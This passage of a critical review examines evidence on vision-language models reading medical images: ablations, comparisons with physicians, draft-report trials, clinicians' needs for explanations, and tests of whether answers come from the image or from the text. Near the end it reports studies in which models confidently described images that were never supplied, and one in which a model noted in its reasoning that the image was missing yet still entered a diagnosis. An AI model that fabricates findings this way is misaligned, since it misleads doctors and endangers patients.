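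In other data the image adds much less. Pi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Image Interpretation to Clinical Reasoning*, combined chest X-rays with notes the ordering physician had written on or before the day of the X-ray. Their system predicts whether a patient will have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death, within a year. This is a forecast, not a diagnosis, but the study is useful here because the notes contain no radiologist's reading of the X-ray. The researchers ran an ablation, removing one input or component to measure how much the result depended on it. The table shows AUROC for the system before a final round of training, and for a separate, simpler model that used only the notes.

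| Patients | X-ray only | Notes only | Both | Separate notes-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, development group | 0.682 | 0.693 | 0.718 | 0.743 |
| MIMIC, a public research database | 0.638 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.798 |
| Mayo Clinic emergency department | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.804 | 0.804 |

Within the system, the X-ray improved the forecast in both Mayo groups and made no difference in MIMIC. The final round of training raised the emergency figure to 0.843 and left the other two almost unchanged, at 0.720 and 0.760. The simple notes-only model beat the finished system in two of the three groups, which contradicts the claim in Pi and colleagues' abstract that the system consistently outperformed models with a single input. An ablation can make a second input look valuable when the system uses the first one badly, so the comparison that matters is with the best single source of information,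 as Baydili and colleagues ask.

### General models against physicians

Three studies in the review by Eauchai and colleagues compared general models directly with physicians. The physicians were slightly more accurate in the eye study and in a study of GPT-4o on 45 emergency abdominal CT scans. Those in the CT study were radiology residents, who are still in training.

The third study had a very different result. It covered 53 patients, each with one of two kinds of tumour in the same small region beside the brainstem. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had accuracies between 18.9% and 52.8%, compared with 79.2% for a radiologist and 92.5% for a neuroradiologist. Someone who knew there were only two options could have got about half the cases right by guessing. The general models GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did badly on diseases of the larynx, each diagnosing fewer than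 30% of 50 patients correctly.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. An October 2026 study in *Emergency Radiology* tested a later one, GPT-5, on wrist X-rays, according to the news site Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026). The researchers showed the model 396 front-view images from a Stanford University database, each in a new conversation. They asked only whether the image showed a fracture, yes or no, and gave no symptoms or history. Two orthopaedic specialists had agreed on the right answers.

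GPT-5 gave no clear answer for 26 images, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. It detected a fracture in 87 of the remaining 170 images that had one, a sensitivity of 51.2%. It reported fractures in 59 of the 200 images without one, so its specificity was 70.5%. Overall, it was right on 61.6% of the images, while a program that always answered "no fracture" would have been right on 54%. If the unclear answers count as failures, its accuracy drops to 58%.

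A "yes" from GPT-5 therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If a doctor already puts the chance of a fracture at 50%, that answer would raise it to about 63%, and the doctor would still need a proper reading of the film. The test was harsh in some respects, because doctors usually have more than one view of an injured wrist and know where it hurts. The researchers limit their conclusions to one version of the model, one prompt and one part of the body. But the result shows how little a general model may get from an image when it has no text to go with it.

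GPT-5 has done far better on written cases. Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator uses several GPT-5 agents that analyse symptoms and history, choose tests and discuss the results before settling on a diagnosis. The Geek's *Microsoft создала ИИ-врачей, которые ставят диагнозы точнее людей* reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. General practitioners correctly diagnosed 36% with reference works and 22% without. On cases from a Boston emergency department, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. Neither comparison included a team of specialists, which a hospital would normally assign to a puzzling case. Choosing and interpreting tests is also a different skill from reading a scan, so a high score on these cases is weak evidence that the same model can find a fracture.

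### Physicians who have a model's suggestions

Most hospitals care more about whether a model helps doctors do better than about whether it beats them. Only one of the 18 studies tested whether a model helps doctors, in a randomised trial of EyeFM, the LLaVA-style model for eye disease. Its developers trained it on 14.5 million eye images of five kinds and about 400,000 clinical texts.

The trial involved 668 patients in China. One group of ophthalmologists received EyeFM's suggested diagnoses before finalising their own assessments, and a control group worked without the model. The ophthalmologists who used EyeFM diagnosed 92.2% of their patients correctly, compared with 75.4% in the control group.

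This study is the review's best evidence that a multimodal model can help a clinician, and Eauchai and colleagues single it out as high-quality. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval around the 17-point gain would run from roughly 11 to 22 points. It would be wider if a few doctors each assessed many patients, because one unusually good or bad doctor could then shift a group's result. For the same reason, it matters whether the study randomized doctors or patients, which is unclear from the review.

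The control group had no substitute for EyeFM, so the trial doesn't show whether a cheaper image-only detector or a second ophthalmologist would have helped as much. The two percentages combine the patients whom the model helped with any whom it harmed, so they don't show how often a doctor who would have been right changed to a wrong answer because of EyeFM. EyeFM is also a specialist system, so its success is weak evidence for asking a general chatbot about a chest X-ray. The reviewers recommend that hospitals use VLMs to assist doctors, not to replace them. That advice is sensible, but the evidence for using VLMs to assist doctors comes from one trial in one specialty.

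### Draft reports

Much of the recent evidence on assisted reading comes from systems that draft reports for radiologists to edit and sign. Researchers can judge either the draft or the signed report.

In 2025, a South Korean team asked seven thoracic radiologists to judge unedited AI-written chest X-ray reports. They rated more than 85% acceptable, about the same as for reports written by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. The team did not prepare a reference report for each X-ray, so the ratings rest on the opinion of expert readers, who may miss the same faint findings as the model.

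Mosaic Clinical Technologies, whose drafting models also analyse the previous exam and the clinical context, has published larger numbers. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* describes the company's internal study of 237,905 exams that radiologists had originally read without AI. Panels of radiologists reviewed a sample of cases in which the draft, the original report or both mentioned a finding, without knowing which source it came from. The models' additional confirmed findings amounted to an average gain in detection of about 40% across 50 conditions, and 73.4% for fractures on head CT. Mosaic also states that the drafts had clinically significant errors no more often than the original reports.

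A gain in detection measures the extra cases a model finds, but not the cases it misses. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a test at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, where Aidoc's image-only aneurysm detector ran in the background while radiologists read 3,856 brain scans without seeing its results. The detector found 55 aneurysms that were absent from the radiologists' reports, which would have raised the number detected by 39%. It also raised 46 false alarms and missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists had found. Its sensitivity was 84.6%, against 71.8% for the radiologists, but only 78.2% of its positive findings were correct, against 92.7% of theirs.

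Both sensitivities are probably overestimates. Specialists reviewed only the scans on which the detector and the radiologist disagreed, so an aneurysm that both missed was not counted. Mosaic's method has the same problem, because its panels reviewed only cases where at least one of the two had reported something. The 39% is what the hospital would have gained if radiologists had accepted every correct alert and rejected every false one.

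Models that draft reports can miss many findings before a hospital adapts them. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, tested one on consecutive outpatients from 143 centres, so the cases were not hand-picked. The model detected 62.6% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. After further training on more than 150,000 of the company's own exams, it detected 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity.

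Studies of the final report, signed by a radiologist, better reflect what patients receive. At Northwestern University's health system, researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with an AI draft between November 2023 and April 2024 with 11,980 reported without one in the same period. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient with the drafts, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency*, and a review of 800 of the cases found no difference in accuracy. In a smaller experiment with 758 chest X-rays, drafts cut five radiologists' average reading time by 42% and made them more sensitive to several abnormalities, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*.

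On 30 November 2026 Aidoc released results for its own drafting system, First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the study as preliminary. Specialist radiologists graded more than 20,000 reports without knowing which ones a colleague had written with First Read's help. They recorded the disagreements likely to matter clinically.

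| Type of scan | Important disagreements without First Read | With First Read | Fewer per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 20 |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 15 |

Aidoc presents these as relative reductions of 45% and 31%. The last column is more useful to a department deciding whether to buy, because it gives the number of reports that would change. The results don't necessarily conflict with the Northwestern study. If half of its 800 reviewed X-rays had drafts, a fall from 4.8% to 3.3% would have meant about six fewer errors, too few to distinguish from chance.

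Aidoc's study has two strengths: it was large, and its graders were blinded. However, the grades measure agreement between radiologists, with no biopsy or later scan to establish who was right. If radiologists tended to work without the draft on difficult scans, or if more careful radiologists were the ones who used it, First Read would not explain all of the difference between the groups. Aidoc also stands to profit from the benefit it reported. First Read was still investigational, although the FDA had given it a breakthrough designation for chest X-rays by June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

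## What do clinicians ask about a model and its answers?

Accuracy figures summarise results over many patients, but a doctor using a model has to judge a single answer about a single patient. Since 2019, several research teams have asked clinicians what else they would want to know. Most of these studies interviewed 8 to 21 clinicians, and people interested in AI are more likely to agree to an interview, so the studies are better evidence of which questions clinicians ask than of how common each question is. The tools discussed mostly analysed either images or patient records, and none of the studies focused on VLMs.

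### Questions before a hospital adopts a model

Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer (*Hello AI*, 2019). Before using the model, the pathologists wanted to know its strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it graded cancers strictly or leniently. They wanted this information as well as the reasons for each prediction, and compared it with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

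The team then tried to answer these questions in training material for a prostate cancer model. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard accuracy measures were little help. Pathologists didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case, so they couldn't tell when to trust the model over themselves. They asked how it performed on specimens they found difficult, which the team couldn't answer at first because nobody had labelled those specimens. They also wanted to know whose diagnoses had served as the right answers in training. When the team asked an engineer on another project what a model's inputs were, the engineer replied "images and metadata". The team got a more useful answer by asking which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model does not receive.

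In a study, 20 pathologists graded cancers with a model's help. The advice they found most useful was to consider the model's answer carefully if they were hesitating between the two lowest grades and it chose the lower one, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too high. Nine of the 17 who gave feedback recalled this advice. Those nine graded 78% of cases correctly with the model's help, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without the model, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, so the nine do not seem to have been much better pathologists to begin with. But the researchers made the comparison after the study had ended, and it can't prove that the advice caused the difference.

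Clinicians in other fields also ask about a model's background. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. In about half the interviews, the clinician brought up topics such as the training data, the number of patients or the validation without being asked.

Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop medical AI or introduce it into hospitals. The clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data, and to know whom the developers had left out, with one giving the examples of pregnant women and people with a body mass index over 30. Another pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 could still be a poor choice if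 its balance of sensitivity and specificity didn't suit the clinical question. Participants also commented on three standard formats for describing a model and found none sufficient.

An accurate model can still give bad advice if clinicians use it for the wrong purpose. Mingels describes INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after patients complete curative treatment. Zhao and colleagues used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate. Some of the AI experts wanted software to block such uses. Clinicians were divided, because a rigid limit can exclude a patient whom the model would suit. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. The clinicians also doubted that busy colleagues would read pop-up warnings.

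### Questions about one patient

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each doctor considered an imaginary case in which the software's output was a surprise. The intensive care doctors imagined getting an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency doctors imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high risk.

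The doctors wanted to know which facts had produced a model's warning, so they could compare those facts with their own assessment and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They could accept a model that did worse on some patients if they knew why. In an emergency, few would find examples of similar patients useful, because there would be no time to study them.

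They also asked for a certainty score. Because they already had too many alarms, they suggested that software could issue a warning only when the score was very high. A score alone can raise further questions. In design sessions with three physicians for *CheXplain*, a project on explaining AI readings of chest X-rays, a radiologist wanted to know why the AI was only 90% sure and what accounted for the other 10%.

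*CheXplain* (2020) began with a survey of 39 doctors who refer patients for scans and 38 radiologists. Eighteen of the 77 saw a longer list of possible diagnoses as a way to explain an X-ray result. The referring doctors were more likely to want an explanation from the AI when they thought it was wrong or were unsure who was right. They may therefore ask few questions about a wrong answer that matches what they already suspected.

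Six more participants tried a later version of the system, which showed the patient's earlier X-rays beside the current one. Two of them wrongly believed that the AI had analysed the earlier images too. A doctor who made this mistake with the 79-year-old might take the lack of comment about change as evidence that her lungs looked the same last year. The opposite mistake, assuming that a model has not used the history when it has, leads doctors to count the same evidence twice.

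Clinicians may also ask what would change the answer. Röber and colleagues showed their interviewees a "counterfactual" explanation, which gives the smallest change in a patient's data that would have changed the prediction. Some found it more insightful than a simple ranking of the most important facts, but slower to understand. One objected that it described a different patient, and saw no obvious reason to choose that patient over countless others.

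A counterfactual also describes the model, not the disease. Suppose a model would have answered "heart failure" instead of "pneumonia" if the 79-year-old's temperature had been normal. Paracetamol might lower her temperature and so change the model's answer, without changing anything in her lungs. Her doctor probably wants to know which further test would distinguish the two diagnoses. The doctors in Toronto likewise found explanations most useful when they led to an action, such as ordering another blood test.

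### Radiologists and the doctors who refer patients to them

Some clinicians can check a model's explanation more easily than others. If the model answers "pneumonia, right lower lung", a radiologist can look at that part of the film and disagree. An emergency doctor can look too, but with less training in reading X-rays, and a family doctor may have only the written report.

*CheXplain* distinguishes explanation (how the AI got from the image to its finding) from justification (outside evidence that the finding is right). This evidence includes earlier images, other kinds of scan, the patient's history and how common the disease is. It recommends more explanation for radiologists and more justification for referring doctors. For the 79-year-old, a radiologist might ask which features of the hazy area suggested infection rather than fluid. An emergency doctor might find it more useful to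 know that the area was absent from last year's film.

There is little evidence for this division. The survey's questions about AI went only to the referring doctors, and only one of the nine people who worked with the prototypes was a radiologist. The referring doctors also wanted the AI to mark areas of concern on the image. Such marks can help them, at least when the AI's advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested only correct advice and found a significant gain for emergency and internal medicine doctors but not for radiologists.

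Two more recent studies seem to show a sharper contrast between radiologists and referring doctors. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich with experience of AI. All 18 said saving time mattered to them, 17 named accuracy and reliability, and nine named transparency. Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of AI in radiology*, surveyed 169 German internists, surgeons and general practitioners who refer patients for scans. Transparency was the main factor in trust for 56.3%, followed by clear rules on liability for 25.0%.

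However, half of the radiologists also raised transparency, which is close to the German figure. The interviewers also counted every factor a radiologist mentioned, while the survey recorded one main factor per doctor. "Transparency" in the survey covered both how a model works and what data it was trained on, and accuracy was not among the factors Gotta and colleagues report. The survey therefore can't show that referring doctors value explanations more than accuracy, or more than radiologists do. The two groups can check different things, which is a better reason to give them different information.

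### Do clinicians need explanations at all?

Some clinicians would be satisfied with proof that a model works. Three of the eight who discussed this with Röber and colleagues said that trust follows once a device has passed testing and certification. They already rely on laboratory results without knowing exactly how the equipment works or when it was last calibrated. The best argument for this view is that patients benefit from correct diagnoses, and only comparing a model's diagnoses with the true ones can show how often it is correct. An explanation may also be wrong, and a convincing one could make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject.

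*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) describes a study in which 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses considered two cases where software had correctly warned that a patient would deteriorate. Two explanation methods each listed three main reasons for the warning. In one case, the first method's top reason was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method did not list it. The conflict did not much trouble the participants, given that the warning was correct. Six of the 14 expressed more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations. The study also concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as clinicians gain experience with it.

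But both warnings in the exercise were correct. A doctor at the bedside doesn't yet know whether a warning is correct, and that is when an explanation would be most useful. The interviews show that clinicians will forgive a poor explanation of a right answer, but not that they can do without explanations. Twelve participants also said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. This is risky, because a wrong answer can also come with familiar reasoning.

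The best argument for explanations is that a model's average accuracy doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. If a model is right for 90% of patients, a doctor using it still has to find the other 10%. A doctor who knew that the answer "heart failure" came from the 79-year-old's old report could discount it and look again at the film.

*Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics*, an ethical discussion of radiology and pathology, argues that people who trust technology blindly can hardly have the knowledge that responsibility requires. A clinician in Röber's study similarly said that a doctor may trust a device and still be uneasy about answering for a decision that wasn't their own. The ethics paper recommends that physicians generally be able to trace an AI result, but that hospitals judge for each process whether tracing is necessary and helpful.

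Both arguments for explanations hold only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the output. If the model relied on the old report but its explanation cites fluid in the lungs, the doctor will be less able to catch the error, despite feeling better informed.

*Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Radiologists, IT Specialists, and Industry*, a 2019 survey of 123 people from these groups, found that 93% agreed plausibility checks are important for understanding an AI's decisions and 91% agreed validation is mandatory. Most of the radiologists Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed did not need the full technical details, but many wanted the kind of basic knowledge they have of MRI scanners, which is enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. By that standard, an explanation is useful if it helps clinicians spot wrong answers, and experiments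 can test whether it does.

### The comparison with drugs

Refusing a well-tested diagnostic model only because nobody can explain how it works seems inconsistent with how medicine treats drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it prevents relapses, although researchers still disagree about how it works. A convincing mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a drug will help. In the 1980s, doctors gave some patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such beats were a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died. Medicine then rejected those two drugs for such patients.

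The comparison with lithium also sets a high standard for testing, because drug trials measure what happens to patients. Most studies of diagnostic models measure only accuracy, and randomised trials of doctors working with a model, like the one of EyeFM, are rare. Lithium also stays the same from year to year, while a developer can update a model, and a VLM's answer may change with the wording of the request. Doctors can check the level of lithium in a patient's blood, but they often have to start treatment before anyone can confirm a model's diagnosis.

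Doctors who prescribe lithium also know a lot about how to use it. The label lists who should not take it and which other drugs are dangerous with it. Ibuprofen, for example, can raise lithium to a toxic level. A doctor can avoid that interaction without knowing how lithium works, but needs to know what else the patient is taking. In the same way, the 79-year-old's doctor needs to know whether a 67% chance of pneumonia already takes her fever into account. Mingels recommends warnings for AI tools that are about as specific as those on a drug label.

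The comparison with drugs supports using a model whose inner workings are unknown, provided that trials have tested it on similar patients, but it gives little reason to tell doctors only the diagnosis. A developer can report what information the model received, how often it is right at a given level of confidence and what the alternative diagnoses are without explaining how the model works. What the diagnosis depended on is the hardest thing to report without that explanation.

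### Matching questions to evidence

In the table below, a model has received the 79-year-old's film and record and answered "heart failure".

| When the question arises | Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Did the model learn from patients like her, and from bedside films like hers? | A description of the training patients, including whom the developers left out, and of who supplied the right answers |
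| Before adoption | Where does it fail? | Error rates for separate groups, such as older patients with both pneumonia and heart failure, beside clinicians' error rates on the same cases |
| Before adoption | How readily does it report heart failure? | Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use |
| Before adoption | Is it meant for feverish patients in an emergency department? | A statement of intended use, and a study of the model in that use |
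| For this patient | Did it receive her symptoms and last year's report? | A record of the exact images and text that went into the model |
| For this patient | Does the answer rest on her lungs or on the words "heart failure" in the report? | Repeat runs with the film or the report removed or changed, using a method that researchers have tested on many patients |
| For this patient | What else could it be? | A list of diagnoses from a method that includes the right one at a known rate |
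| For this patient | How sure is it? | A confidence score that researchers have checked against the final diagnoses of similar patients |
| For this patient | What would change the model's answer? | Repeat runs with one fact changed at a time |
| For this patient | Which further test would settle the diagnosis? | Clinical studies of how well each test separates pneumonia from heart failure |

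## Did the answer come from the scan or from the text?

If a model answers "heart failure" for the 79-year-old, her doctor can't tell from the answer alone whether the model relied on her chest film or on last year's report. Researchers test this by changing only one input and checking whether the answer changes. They can remove the film, replace it with another patient's, or pair it with text that contradicts it.

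### Removing the image

If a model gives the right answer without the image, the text was enough to produce it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and skin photographs, repeating each request 200 times. It reported diseases more often than normal results, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. If a hospital's software failed to attach an image, the model could therefore still return an urgent diagnosis.

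Newer models differ widely in how they handle a missing image. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested three of them by asking for a diagnosis from an attached image when none was attached. The models had to answer on a form with separate fields, and most of the prompts gave the patient's age, sex and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always left the diagnosis blank. GPT-5.4 named diseases for all 36 combinations of patient and image type. When a young Black patient asked about a chest X-ray, it most often named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time for 30 of the 36 combinations, but it named melanoma in 94 of 100 answers to a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". It always refused when the prompt didn't describe the man or said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole".

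In 62 of those 94 answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Software that copied only that field into the patient's record would lose the warning. This is a harsh test because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, although a failed upload could produce a similar request. Melanoma is more common in older white men, so the answer may reflect true disease rates, but the patient had asked for a reading of his photograph.

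Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six widely used sets of test questions, three of them medical, without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. That figure isn't corrected for lucky guesses. One of the medical sets has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

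Better evidence comes from a small language model that cannot process images. The researchers trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answer options must have contained clues to many of the answers. This is a reason to doubt the test more than the radiologists, since a model that has learned the patterns in one set of questions cannot examine a patient's X-ray. It also doesn't prove that the larger models used the same clues when they had the images.

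The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three sets. On the microscopy set, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of this fall comes from the selection, because the researchers kept a question only if all three models got it wrong without the image. The cleaned sets are useful for comparing those three models, but scores on them underestimate how well each model reads images.

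Results from the Japanese radiology board examination are less extreme. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 233 questions with and without their images. OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with the images and 67% without, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% and 59%. The images made a statistically significant difference for only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with them. Each question had five options, so 67% without images is far above guessing. o3 might have scored even higher if the prompt had not told the models that there would be no images. In most categories of question, GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so.

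Removing the image shows how well a model can answer from the text alone, but not how it uses the image and text together. For example, o3 may still have used the image on many of the questions it could answer from the text. A large drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect how the model responds to a missing input, as IRENE's probably did.

### Swapping in another patient's film

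A swap avoids the missing-input problem because the model always receives a real X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues used swaps to test eight systems with published weights. Five read images and text, two read only text, and one reads only images. The researchers put together 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and, for the swaps, used the 1,852 that asked whether a particular finding was present.

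Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the 79-year-old's film shows fluid in the lungs. The researchers would keep the question the same and replace her film twice. The answer should stay "yes" with a film from another patient who has fluid in the lungs and change to "no" with a film from a patient who doesn't.

Google's Gemma-4-26B had about 1,200 correct answers to test in this way. It changed 22.3% of them when the new film had the same finding, and 53.6% when the new film had the opposite one. The first figure shows how often the answer changes merely because the film is different, so the researchers subtract it from the second:

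53.6 − 22.3 = 31.3 percentage points

The measure is 100 for a perfect reader and 0 for a model that gives the same answer whatever the film shows. The published figure is 30.9 because it covers only the questions the model answered after both swaps.

| System | Correct answers changed, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
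| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's model changed its answers about equally often after both swaps, so the changes had little to do with the finding. Their scores on the full set of questions, 47.9% and 46.6%, could by themselves be mistaken for weak image reading, but a language model that received no images scored 55.3%. On 452 questions about findings that were all present, always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. The text-only model answered "yes" to nearly all of them and scored 91.8%, higher than any model that received both inputs and used the image.

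The swaps prove that the image influences the answers of the other four systems, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a system relied on the text. RAD-DINO, which had no text to rely on, kept 40% of its correct answers when the new film showed the opposite. Gemma kept 46%, so much of the problem must be that these systems misread films.

A swap also replaces the whole film, including the patient's build and the direction of the beam, so it can't show which part of the film mattered. The researchers tested this more directly by blacking out the area where radiologists had marked the finding. Gemma then changed 29.8% of its correct answers, compared with 3.0% when a patch of the same size covered a far corner. This is good evidence that the marked area mattered for some answers. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model ignored the film, because RAD-DINO changed only 6.3%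 of its answers even though the image was its only input. The rest of the film may have contained enough clues to reach the same answer.

On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which may read films better.

### When the text contradicts the film

Neither test so far shows whether a model follows the scan or the text when they disagree. To find out, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, using 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal. They gave eight models each X-ray with text about the patient and asked whether the X-ray was normal.

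With the matching film and text, GPT-5 was right for 83% of patients. When the researchers kept the film and replaced the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they kept the text and replaced the film, its accuracy was 82%. The researchers counted the original patient's diagnosis as correct in both experiments, though only the text supported it in the second, so GPT-5 had followed the text both times. Gemini 3 Pro and the better open models did almost exactly the same.

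Whether this is a fault depends on what the text contained. A reason for the scan, such as "fever, possible pneumonia", records a suspicion, but a radiologist's report describes the X-ray itself, and a doctor with little training in reading X-rays would be sensible to believe it. The text almost certainly included reports that stated findings. The methods section describes the text in one place as a report of the findings and in another as the indication or history, but it calls the contradictory text a report and gives the example of a text describing fluid around the lung. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study that introduced the method, used radiology reports from the same collection of X-rays. GPT-5 also reached 83% from the text alone, which would be surprisingly high if the text gave only a reason for the scan.

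Following such a report is less unreasonable than the fall to 18% suggests. With only the film, GPT-5 was right for 67% of patients. If its mistakes with the film are unrelated to its mistakes with the text, the text is right about 71% of the time in ordinary cases where the two point to different answers. A model that has learned to rely on the text will do well unless the text is always wrong, as it was in this experiment. It is more troubling that telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference, because a doctor who suspects that a report belongs to another patient needs to be able to tell the model to disregard it.

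*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) separated the kinds of text that the earlier experiment had combined. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 chest X-rays. Each model first chose one of 12 labels from the X-ray alone. For the cases it got right, the researchers then added a text and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. A radiologist had rewritten each misleading text so that it pointed to a plausible but false finding. The table gives averages over the ten models.

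| Text added to the film | Switched to a wrong answer, misleading text | Share of those switches that matched the false finding | Switched to a wrong answer, reliable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 45.6% | 64.2% | 31.3% |
| Report on an earlier film | 60.9% | 64.7% | 28.1% |
| Preliminary note on the current film | 78.1% | 85.3% | 13.3% |

The models abandoned 45.6% of their correct answers when the reason for the scan was misleading, but they also abandoned 31.3% when it was genuine, so the false content accounts for only about 14 points. The difference between false and genuine text is about 33 points for an earlier report and about 65 for a preliminary note. The models were right to give the most weight to text that described the current film, but they gave it far too much weight when it was wrong. The 79-year-old's old report belongs in the middle row. It describes her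 heart and lungs as they were a year ago, so a model should treat it as background.

Unlike misleading text, misleading images usually did not pull the models towards a particular wrong diagnosis. When the researchers added another patient's film as if it were the patient's earlier X-ray, the models switched to a wrong answer in 35.7% of cases, but only 18.0% of those switches matched the finding in the added film.

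These percentages are a poor guide to how often a hospital would see such errors. Without text, the models were right for only 8.3% to 35.8% of the films, and guessing among 12 labels would give about 8%. Some of the correct answers that changed when text was added must have been lucky guesses, and losing a lucky guess matters little. The models also had to reply with a single letter and could not decline to answer.

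Lee and colleagues partly remedied the problem in GPT-5.5 by telling it to prefer the image whenever the text disagreed. Switches fell from 76.7% to 41.1% after a misleading preliminary note, and from 54.8% to 37.0% after a misleading earlier report. Telling the model only that the image was the main evidence did not clearly help, which is consistent with the failure of the similar instruction in the GPT-5 experiment. The researchers didn't test the first instruction with reliable text, so it may also make GPT-5.5 ignore correct notes.

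Asking a model to reason before it answers does not reliably stop misleading text from swaying it. In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) tested FundusExpert-1B, a small model for eye disease, on 100 photographs of the retina. Each showed either bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits. With an outline drawn around the abnormal area, the model chose correctly between the two for 75% of the photographs. Adding a sentence that suggested the wrong finding lowered this to 46%, even though the outline was still there. When the researchers also told the model to describe the visible abnormalities step by step, its accuracy fell to 36%. The extra reasoning gave the false sentence more influence in this model, but larger models may behave differently.

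### Irrelevant history and the wording of the request

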